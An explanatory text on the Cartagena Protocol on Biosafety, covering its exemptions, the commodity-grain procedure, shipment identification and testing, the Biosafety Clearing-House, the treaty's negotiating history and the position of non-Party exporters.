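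Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed*, reported that civil society groups found the guidance not precautionary enough and suspected conflicts of interest in how experts had produced it. The first complaint is strongest against problem formulation, because assessors using this method test only the routes from release to harm that someone has thought of, and nobody has ever released a gene drive into the wild to show which routes exist. Supporters value this limit because it keeps an assessment focused on harms that matter and stops it from growing indefinitely.

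Much depends on who helps the assessors list possible harms. Including ecologists from the region and people who live there would help with both complaints. The Parties did apply an existing conflict-of-interest procedure to the new expert group. They also seem broadly content with the method, since later drafts required future guidance to take the gene drive document's approach into account.

### What the Parties decided in Yerevan

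The new group had 15 suggested topics to sort through, and its work went to the scientific advisory body in Panama City in October 2025, where views still differed widely. According to Third World Network, Malawi had reservations about any new guidance and wanted short technical notes instead, on long-term effects and on how to turn a broad goal such as "protect pollinators" into something an assessor can measure. South Africa also preferred a technical document on the second subject.

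A draft of 22 October 2025 from the Convention on Biological Diversity proposed full guidance on modified fish and modified microorganisms, with technical notes on measurable goals and on the use of living modified organisms in centres of origin. Two days later, the draft that went forward to the Yerevan meeting had most of its substance in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. It allowed at most two new guidance documents and listed seven candidate topics, all in brackets. The added topics included modified algae and organisms that carry genome-editing machinery to control pests. The plan for another expert group was also in brackets.

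The Meeting of the Parties adopted a decision on risk assessment in Yerevan in October 2026. Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) reported in its headline that guidance on modified fish would go ahead, "long after first mooted". The guidance is very unlikely to be binding, because the drafts had provided only for voluntary guidance. Fish are a sensible choice because they can escape from farms and breed with wild relatives in waters that several countries share, and because an assessor trained on maize would have little idea how to count fish.

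## Which shipments need no prior consent?

Most living modified organisms (LMOs) that cross borders never go through advance informed agreement, because they are shipped as grain for food, feed or processing. The Protocol also exempts some medicines, goods in transit, organisms bound for laboratories and any organism that the Parties jointly judge to be low risk. Governments can add exemptions by waiver or by separate agreement. A country can usually still control an exempt shipment under its own law.

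### Medicines for humans

Article 5 exempts the cross-border movement of LMOs that are human medicines, if other international agreements or organisations address them. It lifts all the Protocol's rules on movement, whereas the other exemptions lift only the consent procedure. Insulin made by modified bacteria does not need the exemption, because insulin is a protein and cannot copy genes. The exemption matters for products such as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, a modified chimpanzee virus that carries a gene into human cells.

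The wording was a compromise. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's record of the negotiations, the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) argued that medicines would not harm biodiversity. The EU noted that other international bodies could deal with future products. The Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries, opposed an exemption because no international standards yet existed for newer treatments such as gene therapy. The exemption was therefore limited to medicines "addressed" by other international agreements or organisations. This condition is loose, because "addressed" could mean that detailed safety rules exist or merely that some organisation works on the subject.

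An importing country can still require a risk assessment for any medicine that is an LMO. Animal medicines get no exemption, so a live modified vaccine for wild foxes would need consent like any other release.

### Transit

If a South African firm sends modified seed to Uganda through the Kenyan port of Mombasa, the Protocol requires that Uganda be notified, but not Kenya. The Like-Minded Group had wanted transit countries to be notified too. Under Article 6(1), Kenya may instead regulate the transport under its own law and post any decision about a particular organism on the Biosafety Clearing-House.

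Without the exemption for transit, several governments along a route could hold up seed that none of their farmers will sow. But a lorry taking seed through Kenya to Uganda can spill its load as easily in either country. The Protocol's rules on safe transport and accidental spread still apply to LMOs in transit, although the Kenyan authorities may not know the seed is there unless Kenyan law requires notice.

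### Contained use

Article 3 defines contained use as an operation inside a facility or other physical structure where specific measures "effectively limit" the LMOs' contact with the outside environment and their impact on it. The measures have to work, so a sealed insectary would qualify, but a greenhouse with torn insect screens probably would not.

Organisms bound for contained use do not need advance informed agreement if the work follows the importing country's standards. Early in the talks, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland suggested leaving these organisms out of the Protocol, while most developing countries wanted it to cover every intended use. Article 6(2) is a compromise between these positions. The exemption makes sense because a contained organism is unlikely to do harm, and laboratories would struggle to exchange strains if each one took nine months to approve.

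The importing country may still require a risk assessment before it lets the organism in, and it may set its own standards for the facility. A country with no standards could argue that the exemption's condition cannot be met, but the exporter can answer that the consent procedure covers only organisms meant for release. Norway proposed minimum national rules, with an annex on contained use, but later withdrew the proposal.

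Researchers can also release organisms from containment on purpose, as Target Malaria did with its mosquitoes in Bana. Only Burkina Faso's domestic law governed that release. In a country without a biosafety law, an importer could use the exemption for laboratories to bring in organisms without prior consent and then release them.

### Organisms the Parties agree are low risk

Under Article 7(4), the Meeting of the Parties can identify LMOs that are not likely to harm biodiversity, taking human health into account. These LMOs are then exempt from the consent procedure everywhere. The idea came from Japan, and the Parties appear never to have used the provision.

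Before their 2012 meeting, the Protocol's Parties collected views on whether any living modified organism (LMO) could go on a list of those exempt from prior consent. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Submissions on the Identification of Living Modified Organisms* (2012) reports replies from 32 Parties, but 28 of these were the EU and its member states. The EU, Bolivia, Mexico and Norway thought no LMO could be listed. Brazil disagreed, as did three non-Parties (Australia, Canada and the United States) and industry groups.

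The opponents relied on the case-by-case method in Annex III, under which a finding holds only for the environment the assessor studied. Mexico added that most of its field trial data concerned crop performance, which does not necessarily reveal effects on the environment. Norway also worried about who would be liable if a listed organism later caused damage.

Brazil and its allies replied that regulators had assessed modified maize, soybeans and canola in many environments and had seen no harm to biodiversity from any approved organism, so safety in one country was good evidence of safety in another. That record is some evidence, though Mexico's remark about its trial data is a reason to doubt how hard anyone had looked for harm. But if regulators can only judge an organism's risk for a particular place, Article 7(4) can never apply, which is odd for a provision that governments chose to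 include. The EU and Norway in effect accepted that it could never apply and asked the Parties to reconsider whether it was relevant.

The decision that followed, published in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)*, only invited more scientific information. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *LMOs and traits that may or may not have adverse effects* contains the submissions but no agreed list.

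A parallel effort to identify organisms that *may* be harmful produced little more. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management (Articles 15 and 16)* (2012) reports that the effort turned up only one refusal in the two years before the 2012 meeting. Colombia had turned down an insect-resistant maize, partly because the pest it resists does little economic damage there.

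### Waivers and separate agreements

Article 13 lets a country waive the procedure for its own imports. By posting a notice on the Clearing-House, it can exempt certain imports altogether or allow a shipment to arrive at the same time as its notification. It must make sure that adequate safety measures apply. A draft would also have required it to give reasons and rely on the best available scientific knowledge, but the chair of the negotiations removed both conditions. Under the EU's export rules, *Exports of GMOs to Third Countries*, a European exporter need not notify a country that has posted a waiver.

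Article 14 allows two or more Parties to make separate agreements on LMOs. Movements under such an agreement follow its terms instead of the Protocol's. For example, modified seed that the EU has authorised can move from Spain to Portugal under EU law, without a notification under the Protocol. An agreement must not provide less protection than the Protocol, but Article 14 provides no procedure for checking this. The Parties to the agreement only have to tell the others about it through the Clearing-House.

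### Grain for food, feed and processing

Article 11 covers commodity LMOs, which are shipped for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. There is no official figure for their share of trade. Early in the negotiations, Canada and the United States suggested that the Secretariat measure it, and the developing countries asked for four other studies. The Secretariat did none of this work.

Commodities probably make up well over 90 per cent of trade in modified crops by weight. The world's farmers sow roughly 8 million tonnes of soybean seed a year, while exporters ship around 180 million tonnes of soybeans, most of them modified. Even if all that seed crossed a border, it would be less than 5 per cent of the total weight traded. Commodities' share by value would be lower, because seed costs much more per tonne.

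The countries that wanted a lighter rule argued that grain for eating or crushing posed no significant threat to biodiversity. They included large exporters with a commercial interest in the outcome. Many developing countries answered that grain could spill or be planted, and wanted the full procedure for every LMO. The Compromise Group, which included Japan, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland, proposed the solution, a separate procedure for commodities.

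Suppose that Brazil approves a new modified soybean for sale on 1 March 2027:

1. Brazil has 15 days, until 16 March, to inform the other Parties through the Clearing-House. The notice must describe the modification and the approved uses and include a risk assessment. Approving a field trial does not trigger this duty.
2. Any Party may ask the Brazilian authority for more information.
3. Each importing country may then take a decision under its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol's objective.
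4. A developing country without such a law may declare on the Clearing-House that it will carry out a risk assessment and decide within 270 days, before the first import.

The table compares this with the procedure for seed.

| | Seed for sowing | Commodity LMOs |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the procedure | A notification to the importing country | A Party's approval of the crop for domestic use |
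| Who receives the information | The importing country's authority | All Parties, through the Clearing-House |
| Who must act next | The importing authority, within 90 days | Nobody, unless an importing country wants to decide |
| Time limit for a decision | 270 days, or as domestic law provides | As domestic law provides, or 270 days under a declaration |
| Who pays for the risk assessment | The notifier, if the importing country requires it | Article 11 has no rule, but domestic law may charge an applicant |
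| Effect of silence | No consent | Neither consent nor refusal |

The main difference is that an exporter of seed has to send the importing country a file and wait for an answer, whereas with grain the importing country's own officials do the work. They have to watch the Clearing-House, work out which new crops might arrive, request whatever is missing and find the money for an assessment. This suits countries with well-staffed regulators but works badly for those with small ones, which get no notice through this route if the approving country is not a Party.

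Negotiators fought over the rule on silence late in the talks. A draft from December 1999 would have let a commodity proceed to every Party that had not reacted within 270 days. The Like-Minded Group and the Compromise Group objected that a failure to respond should not count as consent. In the final text, silence implies neither consent nor refusal, "unless otherwise specified by the Party". Whether a shipment can enter therefore depends on domestic law. If a country has no law barring unapproved grain, nothing in Article 11 keeps the cargo out. A country could easily fill that gap by specifying in its declaration that silence means refusal.

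### Whether food grain stays out of the ground

The lighter rule assumes that people will eat or process the grain, not plant it. Mexico is a hard test of this assumption because maize originated there and many small farmers still grow landraces, local varieties they maintain by saving and exchanging seed. The government stopped approving plantings of modified maize in 1998, but Mexico kept importing millions of tonnes of maize from the United States, where farmers grew modified varieties.

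In their 2001 *Nature* paper, *Transgenic DNA introgressed into traditional maize landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico*, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of the University of California, Berkeley, reported modified DNA in landraces from the mountains of Oaxaca. They tested for a promoter, a stretch of viral DNA that engineers use to switch on inserted genes. They found it in four of six landrace samples and in grain from a local store of Diconsa, the government's rural food distributor, but not in maize from Peru or in Oaxacan seed collected in 1971.

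The paper also claimed that the inserted DNA had scattered to many places in the maize genome. Critics writing in *Nature* in 2002 argued that the method behind this second claim had produced false results, and some suspected that contamination explained the first finding too. The journal said the evidence was not sufficient to justify publication, but it did not retract the paper. The criticism weakened the second claim most. The first could still have been right, but six samples were far too few to show how common the genes were.

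In a much larger survey, *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca*, Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) later found no detectable transgenes in 153,746 seeds, collected in 2003 and 2004 from 870 plants in 125 fields. However, those fields lay in only 18 localities, so the survey could have missed modified maize if it occurs in patches.

In *Transgenes in Mexican maize*, Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2009) reported modified DNA in three of 23 Oaxacan localities sampled in 2001 and in none of nine sampled in 2002. In 2004 they returned to two of the three localities where they had first detected it and found it again. If 13 per cent of localities had the genes, a survey of 18 random localities would miss all of them about 8 per cent of the time with perfect tests, and more often with imperfect ones. Two scientists at the testing company Genetic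 ID disputed the 2009 results, calling the evidence insufficient.

The same year, *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico* reported results from a different kind of test. It used immunoassays, which detect the proteins that inserted genes produce, on seed that farmers across the country held in 2002. Six seed lots tested positive for a protein that gives herbicide tolerance and ten for one that kills insects. Together they made up 5 per cent of the sample, which implies that about 325 lots were tested. Such tests can give false positives, but these results were concentrated in the southeast, and random errors would be unlikely to cluster.

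A later study, *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use*, examined how farming practices affect the presence of modified genes in maize. Researchers visited 429 localities in Mexico City, Oaxaca and Chiapas in 2017 and 2018, surveyed about three farmers in each, and collected seed.

Together, the surveys make it likely that modified genes reached some landraces, at low and patchy frequencies. How they got there is less certain. Imported American seed and grain could explain the pattern in the 2002 seed lots from west-central Mexico, but not in those from the southeast, where most of the positives were. Even so, an expert panel of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a body set up by Canada, Mexico and the United States, concluded in *Maize and Biodiversity* (2004) that American grain was the most likely source. These findings don't test Article 11 itself, because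 the 2001 and 2002 samples predate the Protocol's entry into force and the United States is not a Party. But they undermine the assumption behind the article, at least for countries where farmers sow whatever grain will grow.

The panel recommended milling imported maize at the border, which would solve the problem because flour cannot germinate. Article 11 allows an importing country to require this through its own law. Milling would raise costs because it requires a mill and flour spoils sooner than whole grain.

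## How does an importing country learn what is in a shipment?

Mexico can require imported maize to be milled, or refuse it, only if its officials know that a cargo contains modified kernels. They can read the shipping documents, test a sample, or look up the organism on the Biosafety Clearing-House. These sources depend on one another, because a laboratory needs to know which modification to look for, and the documents often list only the modifications that might be present.

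### What the papers must state

Article 18 requires Parties to make exporters handle, pack and transport living modified organisms (LMOs) safely and include documents with each shipment. How detailed the documents must be depends on the LMOs' intended use.

| Intended use | How the papers must identify the cargo | What else they must include |
|---|---|---|
| Food, feed or processing | It "may contain" LMOs | A statement that the LMOs are not meant for release, and a contact point |
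| Contained use | As LMOs | Instructions for safe handling, storage, transport and use, and the name and address of the person and institution receiving them |
| Release into the environment | As LMOs, with their identity and relevant traits | The same handling instructions, a contact point, the importer and exporter where appropriate, and a declaration that the movement conforms to the Protocol |

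A laboratory that sends a modified bacterium abroad for contained use does not have to name the new gene on the shipping documents, so customs officers learn only how to handle the parcel. This is reasonable, since the receiving laboratory asked for the strain and knows what it is. Farmers and regulators who receive seed for sowing need to know its traits, because they will have to manage the plant outdoors.

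### Why grain traders prefer "may contain"

Farmers deliver maize to a local silo, where it mixes with their neighbours' crops. It mixes again in lorries, barges and port terminals. A ship carrying 60,000 tonnes holds roughly 200 billion kernels from hundreds of farms or more. To state exactly which modifications are on board, an exporter would have to test the cargo or keep varieties apart from the field to the ship. Traders call the second method identity preservation. It requires separate silos and cleaned lorries, so traders normally do it only for buyers who pay extra, such as makers of food from unmodified soybeans.

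A set of tests might cost a few thousand dollars, while the cargo would be worth about 12 million dollars at 200 dollars a tonne. The larger risk for the exporter is that, with the ship already at sea, a test finds a modified organism the importing country has not approved. Writing "may contain" on the shipping documents avoids that problem and also protects the exporter from making a false statement.

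An importer learns very little from the phrase "may contain". If farmers in the exporting country grow twelve kinds of modified maize and the importing country has approved ten, the exporter can list all twelve on every cargo, whether the ship holds two of them or all twelve. The importer then has to refuse all maize from that country, test each cargo or accept the risk of receiving an unapproved kind. The list does at least identify the twelve kinds to test for.

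### The 2006 compromise

The Protocol gave the Meeting of the Parties until September 2005 to settle the details for grain. The Parties missed the deadline because they could not agree whether exporters had to name the LMOs a cargo might hold, or whether accidental traces counted. They met again in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 March 2006* (2006), Ethiopia, speaking for Africa, warned that another failure would condemn the Protocol to death.

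Brazil, a large grain exporter and a Party, wrote the text that became the basis for decision BS-III/10. As the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification of living modified organisms* explains, the exporter must state that a shipment "contains" LMOs if it knows their identity "through means such as identity preservation systems". Otherwise it may state that the shipment "may contain" one or more LMOs. In both cases it must give the organisms' common and scientific names, any commercial names, a code for each modification and the Clearing-House's web address. It can put all this on an ordinary commercial invoice.

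The choice between the two phrases therefore depends on what the exporter knows. An exporter that never separates or tests its grain can keep writing "may contain", while one that keeps varieties apart has to be precise. This favours careless traders, although buyers who want a particular kind of grain can still insist on more precise information.

The decision also left large gaps:

- It has no threshold for accidental traces, so the Parties never settled whether a cargo of conventional maize with a few modified kernels needs the papers at all. Governments set their own limits for other purposes. The EU's food labelling rules, for example, disregard unavoidable traces of approved organisms up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient.
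- The detailed rules cover only LMOs in commercial production that have domestic authorisation. An experimental plant that had strayed from a field trial into the grain supply would not be on the list, although an importer would most want to know about it.
- An exporter using "may contain" does not have to list other species. Stray modified maize in a cargo of soybeans can go unmentioned.
- The detailed rules do not apply to trade between Parties and non-Parties.

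Mexico obtained the last of these on the final evening, after it refused the chair's compromise and the closing session stopped for more than three hours. The EU complained that Mexico's changes would lower the standard the Parties had set in a 2004 interim decision, which already called for names and codes.

Brazil's original text would have required the word "contains" on every grain shipment of LMOs by 2010. *Itamaraty lauds LMO identification accord* (Lôbo 2006) reports that, by the Brazilian foreign ministry's account, the final agreement would end the use of "may contain" after that year. Under the adopted text, however, the Parties agreed only to review their experience at their fifth meeting, in 2010, with a view to considering a stricter rule at their sixth.

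In 2010 the Parties postponed the question to 2014, citing limited experience with the 2006 rules. In their 2014 decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification (Article 18)*, they told governments to keep applying those rules and did not mention a stricter one. They also set aside a proposal for a separate document to accompany each cargo in place of the invoice. This is the latest of the 12 decisions in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP-MOP decisions on handling, transport, packaging and identification*. The Parties never formally rejected a "contains" rule, but the "may contain" wording is still in use after twenty years, although Brazil had wanted to phase it out within four.

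### How to read an identifier code

The codes on a shipment's papers refer to transformation events. An event is a single insertion of new DNA at one place in a plant's genome, which the plant's descendants can inherit. Two maize varieties can carry the same insecticidal gene and still come from different events, and regulators usually approve each event separately.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development designed the standard format for these codes. Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON 810 has the code MON-ØØ81Ø-6:

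- **MON** is the applicant. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, but the code did not change.
- **ØØ81Ø** is the event, with zeros added to fill five places. The stroke distinguishes a zero from the letter O.
- **6** is a check digit. To calculate it, count A as 1, B as 2 and so on, which gives 13 + 15 + 14 = 42 for MON. The digits of the event add 9, for a total of 51, and 5 + 1 = 6.

If a clerk types 84 instead of 81, the total becomes 54 and the check digit should be 9, so the error shows up. Typing 18 instead of 81 goes undetected because the sum stays the same.

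An official can look up the code in the Clearing-House to find the trait, the risk assessments and the decisions that governments have posted. When breeders cross two modified plants, the offspring can carry both modifications, and its code then joins the two original codes.

### What a laboratory can find

The usual test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. To screen a cargo, technicians look for a stretch that many modified crops share, such as the viral promoter that Quist and Chapela sought in Oaxaca. To identify MON 810, they look for the stretch where the inserted DNA joins the maize's own, which is unique to MON 810. Strip tests for proteins are faster and easy to use at a port, but they are less specific because different modified crops can produce the same protein. For example, MON 810 and Syngenta's rival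 maize Bt11 produce the same insecticidal protein.

A sample can easily miss rare modified kernels. If one kernel in a thousand carries an unapproved modification, a random sample needs about 3,000 kernels, or just under a kilogram, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in ten thousand, it needs about 30,000. The modified kernels may also be clustered where one farm's grain ended up in the hold, so inspectors have to take many small samples from across the cargo.

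Some things are hard to establish even with a good sample. Once technicians have ground the kernels together, they cannot tell kernels that carry two events from a mixture of kernels that carry one each. A country that has approved each event separately but not the combination would have to test kernels one by one. An event that its developer never disclosed has no specific test, and screening will miss it if it lacks the DNA sequences that many modified crops share. European laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish a small gene edit from an identical natural mutation. Tests also cannot show whether the buyer intends to eat the grain or plant it.

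Almost all Parties have trained some laboratory staff to detect LMOs, according to a 2022 decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023). About half of those Parties wanted more training, and some still lacked reliable access to a laboratory. These figures come from governments' own reports and do not show whether a particular port could identify a particular type of modified maize.

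Customs officers also have to know when to send a sample for testing. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* lists a workshop on detection and the role of customs, held in Ljubljana in September 2025. In 2026 the Secretariat planned to collect material on newer methods for its training manual, including digital PCR and large-scale DNA sequencing. Digital PCR splits a sample into thousands of tiny reactions and counts those that contain the target, which helps measure small amounts. Large-scale sequencing can reveal an insertion that nobody thought to look for, but the results take more skill to interpret.

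### What governments must post on the Clearing-House

Article 20 established the Biosafety Clearing-House and lists most of what each Party must post there. Article 20 sets no deadlines, but other articles set some.

| Record | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approval of a crop that may be traded for food, feed or processing | 15 days after the decision |
| Decision on a seed import under Article 10 | 270 days after the notification arrives, plus any extension or wait for information |
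| Change to an earlier import decision | 30 days |
| Contact point for emergency notices | The day the Protocol enters into force for the Party |
| Laws and guidelines, summaries of risk assessments, other final decisions on import or release, and agreements with other countries | None |

The lack of a deadline for posting other decisions weakens the register. A country that uses its own law for seed imports, as Article 9 allows, must still post its final decisions, but it can do so years later. An official who finds no record of a country's decision on a particular maize cannot tell whether the country never made one or has not posted it.

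In the 2022 decision, the Parties noted that the numbers of records and visitors had been growing. But they also urged governments to supply laws, risk assessment summaries, final decisions, contact details, agreements and reports of illegal movements that were missing from the register. These make up most of what the register is meant to hold. The growth in visitors does not necessarily mean that authorities are relying on the records more, because a visitor may be a student or a seed company.

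National reports, which governments must also post, give some idea of which Parties contribute least. In a separate 2022 decision on monitoring and reporting, the Parties welcomed 135 complete fourth reports and named 31 countries that had not submitted one. Nine of these, including Azerbaijan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Syria, had missed the third report as well. Nearly half of the 31 were small island or low-lying coastal states, where a handful of officials may deal with many treaties. Lack of money is unlikely to explain the missing reports from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. A missing report does not prove that a country has withheld decisions, since a small state that imports no modified seed may have few decisions to post.

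Few governments report early. Jafry's *Upcoming deadline to submit the fifth national report*, a Secretariat reminder sent as the February 2026 deadline approached, reported 24 submissions. It also warned that the official review would use only reports that arrived on time.

Records also go out of date. After the Secretariat moved the Clearing-House to a new platform, the Parties asked governments to check their old entries for errors. If a listed contact has changed jobs, an exporter cannot easily reach the right person, and neither can a neighbouring country trying to report an escaped organism.

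The Clearing-House could make "may contain" more useful. The 2006 decision invites governments to post which events their farmers grow commercially in each planting season, and where. If Brazil did this for every harvest, an importer could rule out any modified soybean that nobody had planted that year, and might concentrate its testing on cargoes from certain regions. But posting is voluntary, and the chair of the 2006 talks at one point proposed deleting the invitation.

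### What exporters may keep secret

The duty to post information does not override Article 21, which protects confidential information. When a company marks parts of its notification as confidential, the authority may ask it to justify the claim. If the authority rejects the claim, it must consult the company and allow an internal review before disclosing the information. It may not use the information commercially without the company's written consent.

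The company cannot keep secret its name and address, the organism's general description, the risk assessment summary or the emergency plans. From these, the public can learn who wants to import what, and roughly how risky the authority thinks it is. They are not enough for a scientist to check the assessment, because the underlying data can stay secret.

To test for one event (a particular insertion of DNA), a laboratory needs the DNA sequence around the insertion, and preferably a sample of the crop to check the test against. The Protocol's lists of required information do not include a detection method. The EU requires a company seeking approval for a modified food or feed to supply a method and samples, and its reference laboratory publishes the methods it has validated. Other countries can use those methods, but only for crops that someone has submitted for approval in the EU.

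There is an exception for the four items that a company normally cannot keep secret. If a company withdraws its notification, the authority must still protect its commercial and industrial information, including any whose confidentiality it and the company dispute. The rule that bars secrecy for the four items applies "without prejudice" to this protection. A company that expects a refusal could therefore withdraw and argue that even the description of its seed should stay confidential. Annex I would still require it to disclose the withdrawn notification to the next country it notified.

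## What happens when the main exporters stay outside?

The duties to notify importers, label cargoes and post records bind only Parties. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and the United States together grow more than half of the world's modified crops. None of them became a Party, although their negotiators did much to shape the treaty.

### The Miami Group and its opponents

These five countries and Uruguay formed the Miami Group, a bloc of farm exporters, at a meeting in Miami in the summer of 1998. The United States had at first wanted no protocol. *The Biosafety Protocol* (Pomerance, 2000) sets out the American view that ten years of experience with modified organisms had given no reason to expect significant environmental harm, and that invasive species were a more pressing subject. Pomerance ran US strategy for the talks at the State Department until Cartagena, so this is an insider's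 defence.

The United States had not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it could take full part in the talks but could not vote, as Third World Network pointed out. This was a small handicap because the negotiators worked by consensus and Canada, which could vote, became the group's main spokesman.

The Like-Minded Group of developing countries wanted prior consent for every LMO, including grain. Many of its members had no biosafety law, and they thought only a duty on the exporter would give them control over what arrived. The Miami Group answered that a treaty would not help a country police porous borders, and that running such a system could use up money and staff needed to obtain food. It also feared having to seek consent for each shipment, but by the end of the Cartagena meeting the Like-Minded Group was asking for consent only before the first movement of each organism,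 and would have let importing countries waive it for grain.

Gebre Egziabher, who negotiated for Ethiopia, wrote in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that the Miami Group wanted no regulation of modified organisms. That is unfair to the group, which accepted prior consent for seeds and for fish meant for release. It objected to extending consent to the bulk grain trade, which accounted for most of the money.

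The European Union was closer to the developing countries on precaution and on identifying modified grain. It also opposed a clause protecting countries' existing rights under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The Miami Group wanted that clause so that import bans would still need a scientific basis.

### The collapse in Cartagena

Delegates from 138 governments met in Cartagena in February 1999 to finish the text. The chair of the working group, Veit Koester of Denmark, offered a compromise draft to try to break the deadlock. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Report of the Sixth Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group* (1999), more than 50 countries expressed reservations about it. Several called it a "biotrade" protocol, and Mauritius complained that the text had been thrust down delegates' throats.

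Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then moved the talks into a group of ten spokesmen. There the EU offered a package that gave the exporters a good deal:

- The first Meeting of the Parties would decide how prior consent should apply to grain.
- The articles on trade agreements and non-discrimination would go, and a line in the preamble would call for the Protocol and other agreements to support each other.
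- The clause letting a country refuse an import without full scientific certainty would go.
- So would a clause letting a country ask the state of origin to pay for disposing of an illegal shipment.

The Like-Minded Group, the Central and Eastern European countries and the Compromise Group supported the package with an amendment. The Miami Group refused it and proposed suspending the meeting, which broke up at about 5:30 a.m. on 24 February. According to Pomerance, the United States preferred no agreement to one with unworkable procedures. The Third World Network reported that the Like-Minded Group then revived demands it had been willing to give up.

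### The settlement in Montreal

Talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000. Mayr seated the five blocs around a hexagonal table and drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke first. Delegates adopted the Protocol at 4.50 a.m. on 29 January. The main bargains were these:

| Issue | Miami Group's position | Position of the Like-Minded Group and the EU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Shared information, no prior consent | The Like-Minded Group wanted consent for all LMOs; the EU accepted a separate procedure | A lighter procedure through the Clearing-House |
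| Precaution | Mentions in the preamble, objective and risk assessment annex | A working clause in the decision procedure | Clauses in Articles 10 and 11 |
| Trade agreements | An article preserving existing rights | No such article | Three sentences in the preamble |
| Papers for grain | No duty to identify modified grain in mixed cargoes | Identification | "May contain", with the details left for later |

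The Miami Group won certainty on grain by refusing the EU's package, under which a Meeting of the Parties where the United States had no vote could have imposed prior consent on the whole commodity trade. But the EU had offered to delete the precaution clause and the right to request disposal, and both are now in the treaty as Articles 10(6) and 25(2).

The delegates' last dispute was over shipping documents. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) noted that some delegates were surprised it was not over precaution or trade law. Others explained that each side could later interpret the compromise wording on those subjects as it liked, but the cost of identifying grain was immediate.

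Mayr's December 1999 draft of the preamble described the Protocol and other international agreements as "of equal status". In Montreal, negotiators replaced this with wording borrowed from the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. The final preamble calls for trade and environment agreements to support each other. Its next two recitals preserve existing rights without subordinating the Protocol to other agreements.

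Both sides could claim victory. Pomerance called the recital on existing rights a "savings clause" protecting WTO rights and did not mention the recital on subordination. At the closing session, the Third World Network congratulated delegates on putting the environment before trade.

Preambles guide interpretation but create no duties, so a lawyer would turn to the articles. Article 2(4) makes a Party's freedom to set stricter rules subject to its other international obligations, which favours the exporters' reading. A country that refuses a seed under Article 10(6) can reply that it is using a power the Protocol grants, so Article 2(4) does not apply.

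### Who is outside now

Uruguay, which ratified in 2011, is the only member of the Miami Group to have joined. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), dated 6 July, still includes neither Argentina nor Australia. The United States cannot join without first ratifying the Convention. Argentina, Australia, Canada and Chile already belong to the Convention but have chosen to stay out of the Protocol.

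In 1998 the United States had three-quarters of the world's modified crop area, according to *U.S. Derails Biosafety Protocol*. The ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology in farming, counted 190.4 million hectares worldwide in 2019. The United States had 71.5 million, Argentina 24 million, Canada 12.5 million and Australia 0.6 million. These four countries, all non-Parties, together held about 57 per cent. More recent industry estimates put the world total above 200 million hectares and the non-Parties' share lower, at a little over half, mainly because Brazil, a Party, has expanded fastest.

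Non-Parties shipped roughly a third of the soybeans traded internationally in 2024–25 and a little over half of the maize, according to US Department of Agriculture figures that include both modified and unmodified crops. Brazil, which is a Party, shipped more than half of the soybeans. Argentina crushes most of its soybeans before export, and the resulting meal and oil are not living modified organisms, so much of its soybean trade would fall outside the Protocol's import procedures even if it joined.

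### What Article 24 asks of trade with non-Parties

Some environmental treaties penalize countries for staying out. The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members in the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and the Basel Convention does much the same for hazardous waste unless the countries have a separate agreement. The Cartagena Protocol allows trade with non-Parties. Article 24 requires only that movements of LMOs between Parties and non-Parties be consistent with the Protocol's objective. The draft rejected at Cartagena would have required consistency with its "objective and principles".

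Only Parties have a duty to keep their trade with non-Parties consistent with the Protocol's objective. If Kenya, a Party, imports modified seed from the United States, a non-Party, it would normally meet this duty by requiring a risk assessment under its own law. The duty also covers exports to non-Parties. The EU goes further and requires its exporters to notify any importing country before the first shipment of modified seed, whether or not that country is a Party.

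Article 24 also allows Parties to make agreements with non-Parties, though it does not repeat Article 14's condition that an agreement must not provide less protection than the Protocol. The EU's package would have applied that condition to agreements with non-Parties, but Article 14 as adopted does not mention them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin nevertheless summarised the final Article 14 as covering them. The definition of transboundary movement suggests that Article 14 does not, because the definition extends to non-Parties only for Articles 17 and 24.

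When the exporter's government is not a Party, the importing country loses more than notification. That government has no treaty duty to announce newly approved food crops or to warn neighbours of an escape, and the importer cannot use Article 25 to ask it to take back or destroy an illegal shipment at its own expense. The importer can still refuse shipments, because that power comes from control of its own border rather than from the Protocol.

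### How exporters comply in practice

American farm exporters knew before the Protocol was finished that they would have to meet its members' import rules. Seed companies therefore apply directly to importing governments for approval. The industry's stewardship policy asks developers to get approval in key import markets with functioning regulators before they sell a new maize or soybean to farmers. A company that skips this step risks having a cargo turned away.

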